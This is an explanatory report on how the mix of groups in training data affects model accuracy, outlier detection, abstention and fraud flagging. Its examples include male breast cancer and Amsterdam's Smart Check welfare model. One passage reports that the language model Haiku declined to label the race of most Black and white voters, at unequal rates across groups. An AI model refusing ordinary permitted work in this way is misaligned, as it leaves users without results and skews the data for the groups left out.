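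| Task and test group | Trained on men | Trained on women | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, men (ranking score) | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| Liver cancer, women (ranking score) | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.960 |
| Knee swelling, men (average of the two rates) | 85.0% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| Knee swelling, women (average of the two rates) | 85.8% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

On this measure, the knee results are no longer puzzling. Models perform slightly better on each sex when trained on that sex's images rather than the other's, though the differences for men are small enough to be due to chance. In the liver study, training on both sexes gave the best results, but the combined set also contained more cancer cases than either sex's records alone, so mixing the sexes may not fully explain the improvement.

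Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, balanced two heart datasets by adding synthetic women made with SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. In the dataset of 299 patients with heart failure, accuracy in predicting death fell from 84.2% to 76.0%. In the larger dataset on coronary artery disease, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.7%, and the share of women with the disease whom the model missed fell from 25% to 5%.

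Neither result is easy to attribute to the balancing. In the heart failure data, the balanced models missed 67% of men's deaths, up from 28%, although the training set seems to have kept all of its men. Models trained on those men alone did about as badly, so the synthetic women can't be the main cause. In both datasets, the overall accuracy after balancing is exactly the average of the men's and women's figures, which suggests that the test sets were also half women and may have contained synthetic ones. Synthetic patients can be easier to classify than real ones, so the improvement for women with coronary disease could be partly an artefact.

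### Why the results differ

These experiments changed different things about the training data. Larrazabal and colleagues kept the total number of images constant, so raising women's share also meant using more images of women and fewer of men. This design can't show whether women benefited from the added images of women or from the reduction in images of men. It also can't show the effect of adding images of women without removing any of men, as a developer collecting more data would do.

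The effect of a group's share also depends on the model's earlier training. Alloula and colleagues' chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients with or without further training on them. But they mostly adjusted only the last step of models that had already learned from a mix of patients. When they trained whole models from scratch, the effect of a group's share was up to ten times as large. Larrazabal and colleagues retrained every layer of a network that had previously learned only from everyday photographs.

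Alloula and colleagues also found that differences in how the model represented groups internally predicted which groups would be sensitive to their share. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers before its last step. If the lists for men and women with the same diagnosis overlap almost completely, what the last step learns from women also applies to men. A group's rarity in the earlier training data, the model's initial accuracy on the group, and an uneven mix of outcomes were not reliable predictors.

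They measured the separation by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each diagnosis, and two models differ only in their last step, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

The formula gives only an upper limit, but the measured sensitivity also rose with the separation. In two large radiology models, balancing the training images by sex or race had little effect, while balancing them by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three percentage points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore help patients more by collecting the missing X-ray angles than by balancing the sexes. But the separation is hard to estimate for a very small group, so the estimate would be least reliable for the 89 men.

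Some groups are also harder to predict for, whatever the mix of training data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with controlled mixes of sex and age. Adding men improved the results for men even while women remained the majority, so men's poor results came mainly from a shortage of data. But the models did best on younger patients under every age mix. Raumanns and colleagues also cite an Alzheimer's disease model that did markedly better on women despite being trained on equal numbers of men and women.

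The group with the fewest records doesn't always have the worst results. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) tested how well models could recognise patients' race from tissue slides, which is a different task from diagnosis. The models recognised White patients less well than Black patients, even though White patients supplied more training cases. Balancing the training data slightly lowered the average score.

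A model's lower accuracy on a small group is hard to interpret. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), chest X-ray models did worse on the youngest and oldest patients, who were under-represented. The models may have needed more images of those patients, or those patients' X-rays may be harder to read. One check is to retrain the model with increasing numbers of their images and see whether its error on them is still falling.

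### When a faithful mix gives less equal accuracy

A dataset that mirrors its population gives the model far more evidence about large groups than about small ones. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, work out the consequence for a simple model with one input and a separate amount of random noise in each group's labels. The expected difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is

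√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁),

where σ is the amount of noise and n the number of records. The difference is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². With equal noise, that means equal numbers of men and women, while the faithful set has 111 women for every man. If men's labels were twice as noisy, equal accuracy would require four times as many men as women.

In tests on real data, Borza and colleagues found that more representative datasets rarely gave more equal accuracy. Oversampling small groups did not reliably fix this either, and sometimes made those groups' results worse. A procedure that repeatedly added records from whichever group had the worse results often ended up with too many from the majority.

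The researchers drew samples of 2,000 intensive care records with many mixes of patients. At least one mix of ages gave older and younger patients equal results, but no mix did so for sex or ethnicity, where the same group came out ahead each time. On census data about income, a more flexible model narrowed the gap between men and women more than changing the mix did, and often improved overall accuracy.

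Equality isn't the only reason to include extra members of a small group. Rolf and colleagues show that it can also reduce the average error across the whole population. Under their formula, with the same exponents for every group, the best share for a group is proportional to

(population share × a_g)^(1/(p+1)).

Suppose men and women have the same a_g and p is 1. Adding one man then reduces the average error about 111 times as much as adding one woman. Because men are rarer, a reduction in their error counts 111 times less in the average, but adding a man reduces the error for men about 12,400 times (roughly 111²) as much as adding a woman reduces the error for women.

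The best set of 10,000 would then contain about 870 men instead of 89. It would contain about 410 if p were 0.5, and about 190 if p were 0.2, as for the older skin patients. The best number is therefore uncertain, but the faithful share is too low in all three cases, and an even split is far too high for anyone who wants the lowest average error.

### Oversampling with weighting back

A developer can reconcile these aims as survey statisticians do, by collecting extra records from the small group for training, then weighting the data to match the intended-use population when estimating risks and average performance. Each record's weight is its group's share of that population divided by the group's share of the dataset.

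In a set with 870 men and 9,130 women, each man would get a weight of about 0.10 and each woman about 1.09. The effective sample size for an average over all patients would be about 9,300, so weighting the men back down loses only 7% of the precision. Weighting 89 men up to half of the total loses more than 96%. Oversampling men and weighting them down therefore loses much less precision than weighting up a small number of them.

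The weights matter when estimating risk because men's tumours are more often receptor-positive than women's. The overall rate is about 75% in the faithful set but 85% in a set with equal numbers of each sex. Without weights, a model that can't recognise a patient's sex would learn the higher rate from the equal set and overestimate women's probability of having a receptor-positive tumour. If the developer has also sought out receptor-negative men, the weights have to restore the true proportion of each combination of sex and receptor status, not just of each sex.

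Applying these weights during training gives 870 men, each with a weight of 0.10, only as much influence as 89 ordinary records. A simple model would favour women again, although its estimates for men would be less noisy. The developer can instead train on the unweighted records and use the weights afterwards to recalibrate the predicted probabilities.

Average performance needs the same correction. If a model is wrong for 10% of women and 20% of men, its error rate is 15% on an evenly split test set but 10.1% among actual patients. The 10.1% is the right figure for planning across the whole clinic, but a man with breast cancer needs the 20%, so the developer should report each group separately, with its count and margin of error. To measure an accuracy of 80% among men to within three percentage points, the test set would need about 680 men. A random sample would need about 77,000 patients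 to include that many, so it makes sense to oversample men for the test set too.

### More records, or more from the same records

Targeted collection is the most direct remedy when a group has too few records. Rolf and colleagues proved that, for a given set of weights on the groups, a better-chosen mix of records usually gives an equally unbiased estimate of the error with less variance. In their experiments, reweighting helped most when a group was almost absent, but it helped less than starting with a well-chosen mix. On one dataset of book reviews, reweighting increased the error.

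They also tested whether a small pilot could show how many records to collect from each group. From 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, they estimated how quickly each genre's error would fall as data was added, then chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for whichever genre had the higher error. On average, this mix gave that genre a lower error than either equal shares or population shares, without increasing the overall error. But when they planned a dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A pilot can show which group needs more data, but it is unreliable for deciding exactly how much. Collecting more data can also burden a small group, whose members may face repeated requests or lose some privacy.

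A single hospital may not have enough patients with a rare disease, so developers have to pool records from several, which also brings in other differences between the hospitals. In Borza and colleagues' intensive care data, choosing hospitals to raise a sex or ethnic group's share above its share of the test data made predictions worse for everyone. Drawing individual records from all hospitals did not have this effect. Rolf and colleagues found something similar in the skin-lesion archive, where one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving that study out raised the ranking score on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. A developer pooling records of male breast cancer should therefore include women from the same hospitals, or the model may learn to associate a hospital's scanner or stain with being male.

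A separate model for men avoids any competition with women's records, but it also can't use the information in those records that applies to men. The term with the total count disappears from the formula. A separate model is probably worse with 89 men, although it might be better with several thousand men whose disease looks very different from women's.

A compromise is to train the model on a large related group first and then adjust it on the small one. Li and colleagues first trained on 57,691 other people, 8,702 of whom had liver cancer, and then on the people with fatty liver disease. With the last two years of data hidden, the ranking score for women rose from 0.847 to 0.927. A developer could similarly train on women's breast tumours first and then on men's. The gain depends on how much the two groups have in common, and the developer still needs data from real men to test the model.

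Synthetic records take the least effort of any remedy and are the easiest to overrate. Straw and colleagues point out that artificial patients made only from the existing dataset give the model no new information and only change how much weight it gives to what is already there. SMOTE, for example, would place every new receptor-negative man on one of the six lines connecting the four in the faithful set, so a developer could generate thousands without learning what a fifth real one would look like.

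Redirecting attention can still help if the group has many varied members but the model gives them too little weight because the other group is so much larger. A generator can also help if it has learned from outside data. Raumanns and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ktena and colleagues in which artificial images improved fairness on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images. That result is encouraging for images, but it doesn't show that a generator could learn men's breast tumours from 89 examples. A generator trained mostly on women's tumours might produce women's tumours labelled as male, and the model would then learn that men's and women's tumours look alike.

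The developer can test for this by training the model with and without the synthetic records and comparing the results on real men whose data was not used to train either the model or the generator. If there are too few men for that comparison, there are also too few to show that the model is safe to use on them, and the developer may have to withhold the model's predictions for men until more real cases are available.

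## How an over-represented group turns others into outliers

Developers can easily withhold a model's predictions for men if the records give each patient's sex. But records often leave out the trait that matters, or the people the model would fail belong to no named group. In these cases, developers use an outlier detector, which flags records unlike most of the data. Investigators use the same methods to look for fraud. In both uses, the largest group has the most influence on what counts as normal.

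### How a detector scores people

An outlier detector usually works without labels. It summarises the bulk of the data, scores each record by how badly it fits the summary, and flags the records whose scores pass a threshold. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* describe several scores, including a record's distance from the average, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and the error left after compressing and rebuilding it.

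Suppose 1,000 people have each had the same blood test. The results of 990 of them follow a bell curve centred at 0. The other ten belong to a group whose results follow a bell curve centred at 4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A detector can score people by density, which measures how common results near a given value are. With a good estimate, the density at a result x is

0.99 × φ(x) + 0.01 × φ(x − 4),

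where φ is the height of a bell curve centred at 0. At the small group's own centre, the density is 0.0041, almost all of it from the group's ten members. At −3, three standard deviations below the majority's mean, it is 0.0044. Only about one in 740 members of the majority has a result that low, yet a typical member of the small group looks stranger. A detector that flagged everyone with a density below 0.0044 would flag about seven of the ten and one or two of the 990.

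Other outlier scores give the same order. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, and its outlier score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt records. As with a predictive model, a group with 1% of the records has little influence on training, and therefore little influence on what the compression keeps. The crudest autoencoder would keep nothing about the individual and rebuild everyone as the overall average, which is 0.04 here.

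| Score | Typical member of the small group (result 4) | Extreme member of the majority (result −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Density (lower is stranger) | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |
| Standard deviations from the overall mean | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Squared error after rebuilding as the average | 15.7 | 9.2 |

With a common threshold of three standard deviations from the mean, a detector would flag the typical person and pass the extreme one.

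Some methods judge each person against their neighbours instead of the whole dataset. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, explain the most popular of these, the local outlier factor. It divides the density around a person's nearest neighbours by the density around the person, so a score of 1 is ordinary. With five neighbours, each member of a minority group of ten is compared mostly with others in the group and looks ordinary. With 20, at least 11 neighbours must come from the majority, where people are packed more closely, so the score can rise.

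The choice of detection method can determine whether an under-represented group is flagged too often or too rarely. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal rates of true outliers, then removed more and more of one group. An autoencoder flagged the shrinking group too often, as did an isolation forest, which counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest. The local outlier factor flagged the group too rarely, because its true outliers became hard to distinguish from its thinly spread ordinary members. The detectors respond the same way whatever made the records sparse, as Ding and colleagues point out, so a developer can't tell from a flag whether the dataset has a data gap or a natural skew.

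Rarity also has little effect unless the group differs in something the detector measures. If the small group's results were centred at 1 instead of 4, few of its members would stand out. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) tested two detectors on 63,233 photographs of faces with 111 tags, such as "bald" or "wearing hat". In over 70% of the combinations of tag and detector, the flag rates for people with and without the tag differed by less than 20%. Of four possible explanations for the unequal rates, group size correlated with them most weakly, and how hard the group's pictures were to compress correlated most strongly. Bald people were about 2% of the celebrity photographs, but the autoencoder's flag rates for bald and other people differed by a factor of 1.16. For people tagged "chubby", about 6% of the photographs, the factor was 3.

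### Warning and suspicion

A flag means only that a record is unlike most of the others. People use it in two ways, which need different justifications.

An outlier flag can serve as a warning that the model's training data included few people like the one flagged. The prediction could mislead, so the system should withhold it or pass the case to a person, which researchers call abstention. The flag can also be used to mark someone for investigation, on the theory that fraud and danger are unusual, so unusual people are more likely to be fraudulent or dangerous.

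Rarity matters only if it bears on what the user wants to find out. It matters for a warning, because the user wants to know whether the model has enough evidence about people in the rare group. This is true even when the skew is natural, as it is for the 89 men in the breast cancer dataset that faithfully reflects the population.

Whether a rare trait is grounds for suspicion depends on the trait. A clinic that bills for 30 hours of work in a day is unusual in a way that is relevant to fraud, but a person with an uncommon name is not. Ding and colleagues recount that in 2011, Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names, presuming the names were fake. Such a policy could easily discriminate against Africans, whose first names vary a lot.

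Data cleaning also treats an unusual record as a probable error. MIT's notes advise against discarding outliers blindly and suggest that an expert check whether they are "rare data or bad data". In the blood-test example, deleting every flagged record would remove about seven of the ten people in the smaller group and reduce its share from 1% to about 0.3%. Even if the original skew was natural, the deletions would create a data gap.

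### Withholding a tool from men

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend acting on the warning. They discuss a tool for predicting the outcome of breast cancer, which researchers at the University of Cambridge built with data from almost a million women and released only for women. Developers whose model may fail a small group can delay it for everyone, release it for everyone, or release it only for the groups it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu call the last option selective deployment and give four reasons for it in this case:

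- Women need the help now.
- Men are no worse off than before, because their existing care continues.
- A tool fitted to sparse data on men could harm them, and might also become less accurate for women.
- Delaying the tool would deny its benefits to about 100 women for every man with the disease, without helping him.

Men are no worse off only if their care stays as good as it was. If doctors came to rely on the tool and lost practice in judging outcomes themselves, men's care could get worse. Vandersluis and Savulescu want developers to tell excluded patients why they are excluded and to collect the missing data urgently. They also want health services to make human diagnosis easier to get. They want regulators to enforce the plan because a company that can sell a version for the majority has less reason to build one for everyone else.

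The evidence on whether the tool would harm men is mixed. In *Prognostic models in male breast cancer*, van der Pol, Lacle and colleagues (2016) tested four older tools, all designed for women, on up to 158 men. The chance that a tool correctly ranked two men by survival was between 0.67 and 0.72. One of the tools had scored about 0.70 in an earlier study of 5,380 women, so it ranked men roughly as well as it ranked women. But another, Predict, overestimated men's survival. Van der Pol and colleagues suggest that the men's greater age, their shorter life expectancy and missing data could explain this.

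Those tools rank men usefully even though their probabilities are wrong, so withholding all their results from men would discard the ranking too. Recalibration on men's records might correct the probabilities. By contrast, the tumour-image models that Chatterji and colleagues tested also ranked men's tumours less well than women's. Developers can also build a separate tool for men. *Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Male Breast Cancer* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from American registry records of men and tested on cases from China. A developer should therefore test a tool on the men who are available before deciding to exclude them.

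Vandersluis and Savulescu are more cautious about melanoma. Their example is DermAssist, a Google app for skin conditions. Only 46 of the 16,530 images in an early training set for its model showed the darkest skin type. If the app raised more false alarms on dark skin but still brought more patients to effective treatment, they would release it for everyone and publish its accuracy for each group. They would restrict it to light-skinned patients only if it did dark-skinned patients more harm than good. They also acknowledge that poor access to care and past abuses in medical research may have worsened the data shortage. If so, excluding dark-skinned patients could add to that injustice.

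### Objections to abstention

The article *Generalization* warns that a system may repeatedly refuse people from groups that are already marginalised. It distinguishes exclusion on biological grounds from exclusion that follows social categories, which can perpetuate past injustice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) raises the possibility that institutions will use a model's uncertainty as a cover for deliberately refusing people they would prefer not to serve. A threshold on an uncertainty score is harder to challenge than an openly stated rule that a tool is only for women, since a refused person may never learn that the threshold affects one group more than another.

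Abstention, which means keeping only a model's confident predictions, can also widen the differences in accuracy it was meant to reduce. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), this happens because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

| | All predictions | Confident predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 100 right (90%) | 76 of 80 right (95%) |
| Group B | 75 of 100 right (75%) | 30 of 40 right (75%) |
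| Both | 165 of 200 right (82.5%) | 106 of 120 right (88%) |

Overall accuracy rises, but group B does not benefit. Its members get half as many predictions as group A's, and the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 15 to 20 percentage points.

Refusals to label people can themselves create a data gap. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compared tools that infer voters' race from their names. The language model Haiku gave no label to 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of white voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. If an analyst started with equal numbers of Black and Hispanic voters and dropped those without a label, more than three Hispanic voters would remain for every Black voter, even if every label were correct.

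*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most. It proposes judging a small subgroup by its consistency with the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out any fair prediction. This would reduce abstentions, but it relies on the small subgroup resembling the broader groups, which is uncertain for men with breast cancer.

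The most serious objection is that a model can be confidently wrong about a person who looks ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors check whether an input looks atypical to the model or whether the model's prediction is unconfident. Neither check establishes whether the input comes from a population the model was trained on, so some errors are unavoidable. If a man's tumour looks just like a woman's on a slide but behaves differently, the detector can't identify that difference from the slide.

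A table in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows that a model's average confidence was between 56% and 58% for each of 12 groups defined by ethnicity and education, but its accuracy ranged from 55% for white people with some college education to 44% for Hispanic college graduates. A confidence threshold would have treated these two groups almost alike, although the model was wrong much more often about Hispanic college graduates.

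*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, and concluded that those that work best on everyday photographs will probably do less well on medical images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) cites evidence that a harmful change in the mix of patients can escape detection because each image looks normal on its own. Hospitals therefore also need to monitor the whole patient population for such changes.

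The detector's warnings are still useful as a backup for traits that nobody recorded. Where a hospital does record the relevant trait, a simple rule such as "no predictions for men" catches every man, including those whose scans look ordinary. Developers can also count the detector's warnings by group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that greater uncertainty about a subgroup, when it comes from limited knowledge, suggests that the training data contained too few of its members. Repeated warnings about one group can therefore guide the next round of data collection. Meanwhile, the developer should publish how many people in each group the system refuses, how accurate it is for the rest, and what happens to those it refuses.

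### Equal flag rates

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021), in *FAIROD*, simulated two groups and varied their relative sizes. As one group shrank, its members' outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged them more often relative to the larger group. If police or insurers act on such flags, they will over-investigate the minority and, with limited staff, under-investigate everyone else. When a flag marks someone as suspicious, the usual remedy is to change whom the detector flags.

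Their detector, FairOD, aims to flag the same proportion of each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that equal flag rates mean the flagged people have the same mix of groups as the population, so this aim amounts to choosing a reference distribution. But a detector could achieve equal rates by flagging people at random. FairOD therefore starts with an autoencoder and adds two penalties during training, one for correlation between outlier score and group and one for changing the autoencoder's ranking within each group. The second penalty helps only if that ranking was good. FairOD needs to know people's groups during training but not when it scores someone new.

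On six datasets, including one of abusive tweets, FairOD flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates and found true outliers about as well as the ordinary autoencoder. In the real datasets, the larger group was four times the size of the smaller one, so these results don't show how well FairOD would work for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

Shekhar and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such detector can do. Ideally, the share of true cases among the flagged members of each group would equal the group's base rate, so that the flagged people could later serve as a fair sample for training another model. If flag rates are equal, each group has the same share, w, of the flagged people as of the population. Then

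true cases among the flagged = w_A f_A + w_B f_B

true cases in the population = w_A r_A + w_B r_B,

where r is a group's base rate and f is the rate of true cases among its flagged members. An effective detector makes the first total larger than the second. Since the weights are the same, f must be larger than r in at least one group. If the detector also preserves the ratio between the two groups' rates, f is larger than r in both.

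A detector is meant to find a higher share of true cases among the people it flags than in the population, so this result is not a defect in FairOD. It becomes a problem when someone trains a model on the investigated cases as if they were typical. If 5% of each group commits fraud and investigators confirm fraud in half of the people flagged, the new model would learn a base rate of 50%. The prior-odds correction would not fully fix this, because the only honest people in the training data would be those who looked unusual. Investigating a random sample as well would add some ordinary honest people.

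### When real rates differ

Equal flag rates can be unfair if the groups' true fraud rates differ. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with 20 fraudsters in group A and 80 in group B, and investigators can check 100 people. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 fraudsters. If it had to flag both groups at the same rate, it would flag 50 people in each, including 30 honest people in A, and miss 30 fraudsters in B.

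Deepak P and Abraham anticipate this objection. They argue that people don't choose their ethnicity or gender, so groups should share the inconvenience of being flagged in proportion to their size, regardless of assumed crime rates. They also worry that unequal flagging reinforces stereotypes. But in the example, all 30 wrongly flagged people belong to group A, and they are flagged only because their group has fewer fraudsters. That is also bad luck, so the argument from luck doesn't clearly favour equal flag rates.

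Ding and colleagues, who include one of FairOD's creators, later accepted that unequal flag rates can be appropriate when there is good evidence that the base rates differ. In their simulations, FairOD was robust when they shrank a whole group. When they removed only the true outliers from one group, which lowered its base rate, every detector they tested, including FairOD, was less often right about the people it flagged in that group.

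Good evidence is hard to get because past investigators' files will show more fraud in whichever group they checked more. Independent measurements avoid this problem. For example, Cai and colleagues used devices in vehicles to measure speeding, and random audits would do the same for fraud. Without such evidence, equal flag rates are a reasonable default, because they at least stop a group's small size from counting against it.

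Another correction, from *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), combines several detectors and brings the groups' average scores closer together. Equal averages don't guarantee equal flag rates, though, because only the highest scores lead to flags. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) trains a detector to represent the two groups more similarly, and notes that over-flagging a minority also wastes investigators' time.

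Ding and colleagues suggest a separate threshold or detector for each group. In the blood-test example, a detector for the small group would treat a result of 4 as ordinary, but it would have only ten people to learn from. Both approaches also require the user to know a person's group when making the decision, which is illegal in some settings. Shekhar and colleagues rejected such approaches for that reason. Trained classifiers, such as Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, learn from labelled cases instead of rarity and need different checks.

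### How reweighting silences the warning

Rebalancing also changes what a detector treats as normal. Suppose a developer gives the ten people in the blood-test example half of the total weight, so that each counts as 50 people and each member of the majority counts as about half a person. The density at the small group's centre rises from 0.0041 to 0.20, the same as at the majority's centre, while the density at −3 falls to 0.0022. The density for a typical member of the small group is now about 90 times that for the extreme member of the majority. A detector with its threshold at the new density for −3 would probably flag none of the ten.

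Reweighting is an improvement when outliers are treated as suspicious, because belonging to a small group is not evidence of fraud. It may not be enough in practice, because FairOD equalised flag rates better than reweighting did.

It is a mistake to let reweighting remove a warning, because the group's effective sample size is still ten. If the model estimates the group's average on an outcome with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.32 both before and after reweighting. A program that treated the weights as extra people would report 0.045, about a seventh of the true value, so the model's stated confidence would be misleading too. Collecting data from 980 more members of the group would also give the two groups equal shares, but it would reduce the true standard error to 0.03, which would justify removing the warning.

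Repeating the ten records has the same effect as weighting them, and adding synthetic records made from the ten can also remove the warning. A flexible detector may memorise the repeated records. It would then treat the original ten as normal but still flag the next patient from their group as an outlier, and a developer who checked only the training data would think the problem was fixed.

A developer can avoid this by fitting the warning detector to the original records, counting each person once, and using the rebalanced data only to train the predictive model. If the records include the group, the developer should also set a minimum number of real members below which the system gives no prediction, however heavily those members are weighted.

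## A welfare-fraud model corrected in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam began building a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications the city's investigators would examine. The city wanted the model to take over this choice from caseworkers, send fewer people for investigation and find more errors among those it sent. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrong flag harms even applicants who eventually get the benefit.

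Amsterdam was unusually careful. It tested the model for bias, corrected it, tested it again, and gave journalists several versions along with its results. The journalists' findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). But the city judged the model against its own investigators' decisions and had no independent estimate of how often applications from each group really needed investigating.

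### Fifteen features and 3,400 old investigations

Smart Check scored each of 15 features separately and added up the scores. If the final score was above 0.56, the model labelled the application "investigation-worthy". The features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, though they knew other features could be correlated with these.

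Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The training data therefore had a large data gap, because it lacked applicants whom no caseworker had suspected.

Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, describe a more familiar kind of gap in Rotterdam's welfare model, whose training data did not represent young people properly. A developer can look for that gap by comparing the ages in the training data with those on the list of benefit recipients, but no such list shows which applications contain errors that nobody has looked for.

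Selective checks can also make one group look worse than others in the files, as Weerts (2026) warns in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*. Weerts notes that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented in checks by the Dutch student-finance agency. The agency's risk profile was a simple set of rules, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), so the problem isn't limited to models that learn from data.

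The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Harry Bodaar, a city adviser, told the journalists that more than half of investigations into applications found no evidence of wrongdoing. An application could apparently be worth investigating even if the investigation found nothing, so the model was learning to predict a judgement rather than fraud.

### Four ways to measure the first model's errors

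Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants using four measures. All four count flags or wrong flags, but they divide by different numbers of people.

| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (equal under "statistical parity") | Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
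| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistakes, is worse for Dutch applicants.

The figures also imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had the label "investigation-worthy". Rates that high suggest the figures come from past investigations held back for testing, not from ordinary applications. By the same arithmetic, the model found about 44% of the Dutch cases and 59% of the non-Dutch cases.

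The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that every group would face wrongful investigations at the same rate. This share is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. One way to reduce it for non-Dutch applicants is to flag fewer of them, flagging only those with the highest scores. The remaining flags will then usually be correct more often, which widens the difference in false discovery rates between groups. Lighthouse Reports found that this difference grew substantially after the correction.

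Equal false positive shares also don't mean equal treatment for innocent people when the groups' recorded rates differ. If the share were 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who wasn't worth investigating would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. Such applicants make up a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group in these data, so the same share of mistakes gives each of them a higher chance of being flagged.

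### Reweighting by nationality and outcome

In a trial before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals needlessly.

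The city then reweighted the training data by nationality and outcome:

- Among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, those with a Western nationality counted for more and those with a non-Western nationality for less.
- Among the other applicants, those with a Western nationality counted for less and those with a non-Western nationality for more.

These changes go in the same direction as joint balancing, so they are appropriate if the link between nationality and outcome came from caseworkers' past choices. If non-Western applicants actually submitted more applications that needed investigating, the reweighted model would understate their risk.

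The city's records could not show which was true. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply. In the first version, each group has 40 applications with serious errors. Caseworkers find all of them but are quicker to suspect Dutch applicants, so they send 85 Dutch and 67 non-Dutch people for investigation. The files then show errors in 47% of the Dutch cases investigated and 60% of the non-Dutch ones, although the true error rate is the same in both groups.

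In the second version, caseworkers send 85 people from each group for investigation, and 40 of the Dutch and 51 of the non-Dutch applications contain errors. The percentages in the files are the same as in the first version. Dutch applicants also face more needless investigations in both versions (45 against 27 in the first, 45 against 34 in the second), so the pattern the city found in its caseworkers' decisions can't be used to tell the versions apart either. Reweighting would remove a false difference in the first version and a real one in the second.

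Knowing how caseworkers made their choices might have helped. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* (2019), from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes an earlier graduate project on fairness and causality that involved many discussions with local authority experts.

The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Men were about as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and the difference grew. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that correcting for migration background wouldn't guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

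### The 2023 pilot

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The errors now fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

| Who was more likely to be wrongly selected? | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
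| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and gave fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

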